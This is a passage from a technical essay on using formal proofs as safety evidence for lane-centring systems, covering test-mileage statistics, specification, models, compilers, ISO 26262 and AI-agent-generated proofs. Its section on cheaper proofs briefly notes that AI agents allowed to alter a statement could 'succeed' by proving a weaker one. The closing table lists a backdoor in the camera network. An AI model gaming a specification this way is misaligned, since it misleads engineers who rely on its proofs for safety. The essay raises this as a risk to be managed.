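4. The thing they proved is the thing that runs in the car.
5. The assumptions hold in use.

If all five premises are true, a proof should strengthen the safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If one of the last four is false, the proof may still be correct, but it does not apply to the actual car.

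### Testing cannot cover enough cases

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving d miles without one is e^(−λd). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, testers must drive so far that a car failing at that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through without a failure:

e^(−λd) ≤ 0.05, so d ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

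RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) uses human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the formula gives 275 million miles (about 440 million km), the figure *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also reports from RAND. A hundred cars driving day and night at 100 km/h would need five years to cover it. A single failure over that distance would raise the requirement to about 4.7/λ, or 435 million miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a stricter target and a safety factor of two to get 844 million miles. Any change to the software weakens the evidence, because the earlier miles were driven with a different program.

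These distances are for deaths, but lane-keeping systems fail far more often than fatal crashes occur. By the same formula, a failure that happens once per 1,000 km has a 95 percent chance of appearing within 3,000 km. The OpenLKA drivers recorded many failures in 389 hours, and a few laps of a test track can show that a car runs wide in a bend, without any need for a proof. The first premise is therefore false for common failures. It becomes true once engineers have removed those and want to know about the rare ones.

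Errors in decision logic can be rare because they may appear only after a particular sequence of events. *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) describes a study of lane-change software that the Swedish company Zenuity was developing. The car was supposed to change lanes only to the side it had signalled. In some circumstances, it could signal right, check the traffic on the right and then move left. A model of the code had about 1.5 million reachable states. A search of the model took less than a second and produced a counterexample of 43 events, a sequence that a tester would have been unlikely to try by chance.

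The main alternative to formal proof is scenario-based testing, in which engineers concentrate on difficult situations instead of accumulating ordinary driving. Suppose cars meet a sharp bend with faded markings once per 1,000 km. If a system handles 3,000 such bends without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of them, or less than once per million km. They would need 3 million km of ordinary driving to show the same thing.

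The saving depends on knowing how often the scenario occurs and on testing a fair sample of it. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) identifies unsettled questions, including when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how closely simulation matches the road. It finds that neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing is always better.

A proof can cover every speed and starting position within a scenario, but it is no better than a test at revealing a scenario nobody has thought of. Its clearer advantage is that it does not rely on averages. Phil Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message, that an acceptable overall failure rate is not enough, because concentrations of risk also matter. A lane-centring system could have an excellent record per mile and still leave the road at the same bend every day. A proof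 that covers that bend would rule out that failure.

### The dangerous outcomes can be specified

This premise is mostly sound for the car's motion. "The wheels stay between the markings" is a limit on the offset, and "the driver can override the system" is a limit on the force at the steering wheel. Both are easy to write down, but researchers have chosen limits that were too loose, such as the 2 m offset in the code study.

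Leaving the lane is sometimes the safe thing to do, for instance to avoid a pedestrian, so a specification that always forbade it would make the car more dangerous. Engineers must therefore list the exceptions, and the proof depends on that list being right.

Perception is even harder to specify. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that engineers can completely specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" but not "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", because nobody can list all the conditions that make something a pedestrian. It proposes using machine learning only where a conventional program would not do, which usually means where no complete specification exists. Under that rule, the learned parts of a car are the hardest to prove correct.

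The report's answer is a partial specification, a rule that every correct output must satisfy but that some wrong outputs also satisfy. For a lane detector, one such rule could be that flipping the image left to right reverses the sign of the measured offset. A network that always places the lane a metre too far left would fail this check, but one that always reports one and a half times the true offset would pass. Partial specifications can therefore rule out whole families of errors, but a network that satisfies them all may still be wrong.

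People also have to check the specification itself. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes a development process in which a tool proves that code meets its formal requirements. Reviewers still read all the requirements to judge whether each is correct and whether any are missing, because the tool cannot check them against what the engineers meant.

### The model includes everything that matters

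The physics of a car is well understood, and a model does not have to be exact. If engineers are unsure how much the road slopes, they can let the slope take any value within a range, and the proof then covers the whole range. But each range added to the model widens the set of positions the car might reach, which leaves less room to spare in the lane.

The safe set worked out by hand earlier shows how quickly this happens. The table assumes a speed of 30 m/s, 0.85 m of room on each side and enough steering for 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration on a level road. The car appears to point 0.05 radians (about three degrees) towards the nearer marking.

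| What the model allows for | Greatest safe offset |
|---|---|
| Level road, exact sensing, no delay | 0.48 m |
| A road sloping 3 percent towards the marking | 0.43 m |
| A delay of 0.1 seconds before the car steers back | 0.33 m |
| Camera errors of 0.1 m and 0.01 radians | 0.21 m |
| All three together | None: the car may leave the lane even from the centre |

The proof holds with any one of these additions but fails with all of them. In practice the car might still stay in its lane, because it would leave only if all the worst values occurred together. Engineers would have to show that the car never points that far outwards, show that some of the worst values cannot occur together, or accept a probability instead of a guarantee.

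Leaving something out of the model has the opposite effect and makes a proof too easy. If the modelled road never bends and the car starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, a controller that never steers can be proved safe. Selvaraj (2022), in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, warns that subtle modelling errors can lead engineers to prove a faulty design safe, and presents methods for finding them. The thesis also describes how to derive models automatically from software, which removes some opportunities for human error.

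Engineers can also compare a model with recorded drives. The model should allow every movement in the recordings, and a single exception shows that it is too narrow. But if none of the recorded drives were on ice, the comparison can't show whether the model covers driving on ice.

### The proved artefact is the one that runs in the car

Most proofs are about a model or source code, but the car runs compiled machine code, together with stored settings, on a processor shared with other programs.

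Some vehicle software is well suited to proof. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes the control software in Scania trucks. A scheduler calls each module every 10 milliseconds. The module typically reads its inputs from a shared database, does its calculations and writes the results back. The code has no recursion and no unbounded loops, so a tool can follow every path through it. Even a verified module can produce a harmful result if another module has put a wrong value in the database.

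**Compilers and proof tools.** Even if engineers have proved the source code correct, a compiler error can change what the program does. One remedy is a compiler with its own correctness proof, such as CompCert for C. Another is to test the compiled program against the original model. The proof tools also need checking. NVIDIA's process requires each tool to be assessed and, where a tool error could matter, qualified for work up to ASIL D.

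NVIDIA leaves configuration and calibration data outside the process, although a wrong setting in the Acura RDX software led to one of Honda's recalls. Proof tools look for errors like the division by zero in another Honda recall, but they would probably have missed the wrong setting unless somebody had also specified which values were acceptable.

**Timing.** A correct command can arrive too late to keep the car safe, as the study of cruise control with delays showed. Source code alone does not determine how long a program takes to run. According to AbsInt, a company that sells timing-analysis tools, the longest running time depends partly on where the program sits in memory, so engineers must analyse the final executable.

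**Hardware.** A proof about software assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly, so it does not cover a flipped bit in memory or a failing power supply. Backup components and self-checks deal with these faults, and model checking can show that the car switches to a backup correctly, as it has at BMW.

**Updates.** Each new version of the software needs its own proof. Checking the code again can take only minutes, whereas test driving has to start its failure-free distance again from zero. This advantage matters more with over-the-air updates, which allow frequent changes. But the verified version must also reach the car, and Ford's recall of the Lincoln Nautilus showed that repair records can be unreliable evidence that an update was installed. A carmaker could add the matching proof to the version records that UN Regulation 156 requires.

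### The assumptions hold in use

Before a car goes on sale, its maker can test the assumptions on roads it chooses. Afterwards, markings fade, workshops replace windscreens and owners fit different tyres. The table lists who could notice that an assumption no longer holds.

| Assumption | Who could check it after sale |
|---|---|
| The car turns as the controller requests | The car, by comparing the request with its measured yaw rate |
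| Speed and curvature stay within limits | The car, if it measures both correctly |
| The camera points in the right direction | The workshop, or a self-check in the car |
| The measured offset is accurate to 0.1 m | Nobody routinely, since this needs an independent measure of position |
| The markings are visible | The road authority, or the carmaker through data from its cars |
| The driver is ready to steer | A monitoring system, with the weaknesses described earlier |

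Manufacturers' existing duties after sale, under Regulation 155 and ISO 21448, cover attacks and hazardous scenarios in general. A carmaker that relies on a proof would have to extend those duties to the proof's own assumptions.

Outsiders have often noticed problems first, as VinFast's owners and the OpenLKA researchers did. Owners can report that a car steered badly, but they cannot see a 0.2 m camera error that causes no incident.

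Carmakers could do much better with data from their customers' cars. A fleet of a million cars can cover 300 million hours in a year, enough to bound the failure rate at one per 100 million hours if no failures occur. However, the cars would have to detect every violation, and the dashboards that gave no warning in the OpenLKA recordings suggest that many would not. Customers would also bear the risk while carmakers collected the data.

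Runtime monitors can check some of the assumptions while the car is driving. This works well for steering response and speed, but checking the camera's accuracy requires a source of information that does not fail under the same conditions as the camera.

### How a proof enters a safety case

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) shows how to combine a proof, which contains no probabilities, with a safety target stated as a probability. Its example is an automated car that must not hit pedestrians.

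The argument starts from a limit on harm. Impacts below 10 km/h may happen no more than once per 100,000 hours on average, and the limit becomes ten times stricter with each higher band of impact speed, reaching once per billion hours for impacts above 40 km/h. On urban roads at 50 km/h, the car is assumed to encounter a pedestrian in the road once per 1,000 hours. At most 1 percent of these encounters may therefore end in an impact below 10 km/h (1,000 divided by 100,000).

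They then set the probability aside and specify that the car never hits a pedestrian at all. The proof relies on four statements:

- The planning software brakes as hard as possible whenever the situation is not safe.
- The sensors locate any pedestrian within range to within a set error.
- The brakes deliver the requested deceleration to within a set error.
- Pedestrians move no faster than a set speed.

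Finally, they reintroduce the probability by dividing the 1 percent among planning, sensing and braking. If planning violates its statement in at most 0.2 percent of encounters, sensing in 0.5 percent and braking in 0.3 percent, then at most 1 percent of encounters involve a violation by any of the three, even if the violations tend to happen together. Krook and colleagues give no share to the fourth statement, about pedestrians. They assume it without evidence and acknowledge that somebody must validate it for the roads where the car will drive.

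When a statement fails, engineers cannot tell from the proof how fast the impact will be. Unless they have separate evidence that a failure would lead only to slow impacts, the same components must also meet the limit for impacts above 40 km/h, which is stricter than the 1 percent and allows only one per million encounters.

The same structure would suit lane centring:

| Part | What the proof needs | Possible evidence |
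|---|---|---|
| Camera | Offset correct to 0.1 m and heading to 0.01 radians | Recorded drives with accurate positioning |
| Controller | Every command keeps the car in the safe set | Proof about the code |
| Steering | The car follows each request within 0.1 seconds | Track tests |
| Road | Slope and curvature stay within limits | Maps and road surveys |

This lets engineers test each part separately. They can check the camera software on recorded drives before the rest of the car exists, and reuse the recordings when another part changes. The steering still needs tests in which the car responds to its own commands.

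The proof removes the need to test the controller in every situation, but the condition in the camera's row needs about as much testing as before. If a carmaker allows one dangerous departure per 100,000 hours and gives the camera half of that allowance, the formula from the first premise requires 600,000 hours of recordings without a violation.

### What ISO 26262 recommends

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists methods for verifying software units and grades them by ASIL. The table gives a selection of these methods, as reproduced in *Meeting ISO 26262 Guidelines With the Synopsys Software Integrity Portfolio* (Synopsys, 2023).

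| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Semi-formal verification | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Inspection | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests based on requirements | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
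| Fault-injection tests | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

"No recommendation" means neither for nor against. The standard never gives formal verification its top grade, even at ASIL D, so a manufacturer can follow the standard without it. For lane centring, the 2018 rating for too little steering rises from ASIL B to ASIL D if the driver is assumed to be disengaged, so the standard recommends formal verification for that hazard only under that assumption.

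The term "formal verification" has no sharp boundary. Some static-analysis tools can prove that a program never divides by zero or reads outside its memory, and AbsInt counts these tools among formal methods. Static code analysis has the top grade at every ASIL.

According to Krook and colleagues, the standard covers formal methods only for software architecture and software units, where software turns inputs into outputs. It makes no recommendation about proving properties of a feedback system, in which each command changes the next input. Proving that a car stays in its lane requires this kind of proof. Selvaraj notes that UL 4600, a newer standard, highly recommends formal methods. However, UL 4600 is for vehicles without human supervision, and lane-keeping assistance relies on a supervising driver.

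### What cheaper proofs change

Formal verification has long been criticized as expensive because experts had to find the key steps and guide the software through the rest. That work became far cheaper in 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which AI agents wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem originally took more than 350 years to prove, and mathematicians had been working on a computer-checkable proof since 2024.

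*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run by 1,000 agents, which took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one-seventh as long as the first. No researcher directed the agents as they worked, but people had given them 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the first proof.

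For lane keeping, this weakens the objection about labour. Agents could probably find many of the invariants that researchers have had to find by hand, and repair a proof after each software update. Engineers might also have less need for simplified models if they chose them only to keep the proof manageable. But agents cannot prove that a safe set exists when there is none, as in the last row of the table on modelling.

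The objections about specification remain. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant long before anyone proved it. Nobody has a comparably short, agreed definition of "the camera has found the lane". A proof checker would accept a valid proof that the car stays within 2 m of the lane centre, or within 0.85 m, because it doesn't check which limit is safe. Specifications were already a large part of the work at BMW, so easier proofs would still leave much of the work to be done.

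Making proofs easier to produce could make weak specifications a bigger problem. If agents are allowed to change the statement as well as the proof, the easiest way to succeed is to prove a weaker statement. Engineers should therefore settle the statement first and review any change to it. They will also have more proofs to review.

The model must also still be shown to match the real car, and automated reasoning cannot measure a tyre's grip, a steering motor's delay or the condition of road paint. Krook and colleagues noted in 2022 that the value of their approach depends on whether the testing it saves outweighs the overhead of formal methods. That overhead has fallen for the controller, but gathering evidence about cameras, roads and drivers takes no less effort than before.

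### Which evidence covers which danger

The table pairs each danger described so far with the evidence best suited to it. "Monitoring" means checks made after sale, either in the car or across the fleet.

| Failure or attack | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering rule that lets the car drift out | Proof | Whether the model fits the car |
| Coding error, such as division by zero | Proof | Compiler errors and wrong settings |
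| Wrong calibration value | Testing | Rare combinations of conditions |
| Command that arrives late | Proof, on the final executable | Delays elsewhere in the car |
| Random hardware fault | Hazard analysis, with proof of the switch to a backup | Several faults at once |
| Conflict with another steering function | Hazard analysis, then proof of the priority rule | Conflicts that nobody listed |
| Bend too sharp for the steering limits | Testing | Untested speeds, slopes and surfaces |
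| Faded markings, glare or snow | Testing and monitoring | Rare or unfamiliar scenes |
| Inattentive or confused driver | Testing with drivers, and monitoring | Behaviour that changes with experience |
| False sensor message | Proof, if the car has an independent source | Attacks on every source at once |
| Forged steering request | Hazard analysis extended to threats, and testing | A compromised unit with a valid key |
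| Misleading pattern on the road | Testing, in part | New patterns, especially with one camera |
| Backdoor in the camera network | None that is reliable | Triggers that nobody has looked for |
| Scenario that nobody has imagined | None before sale, monitoring afterwards | The first drivers to meet it |
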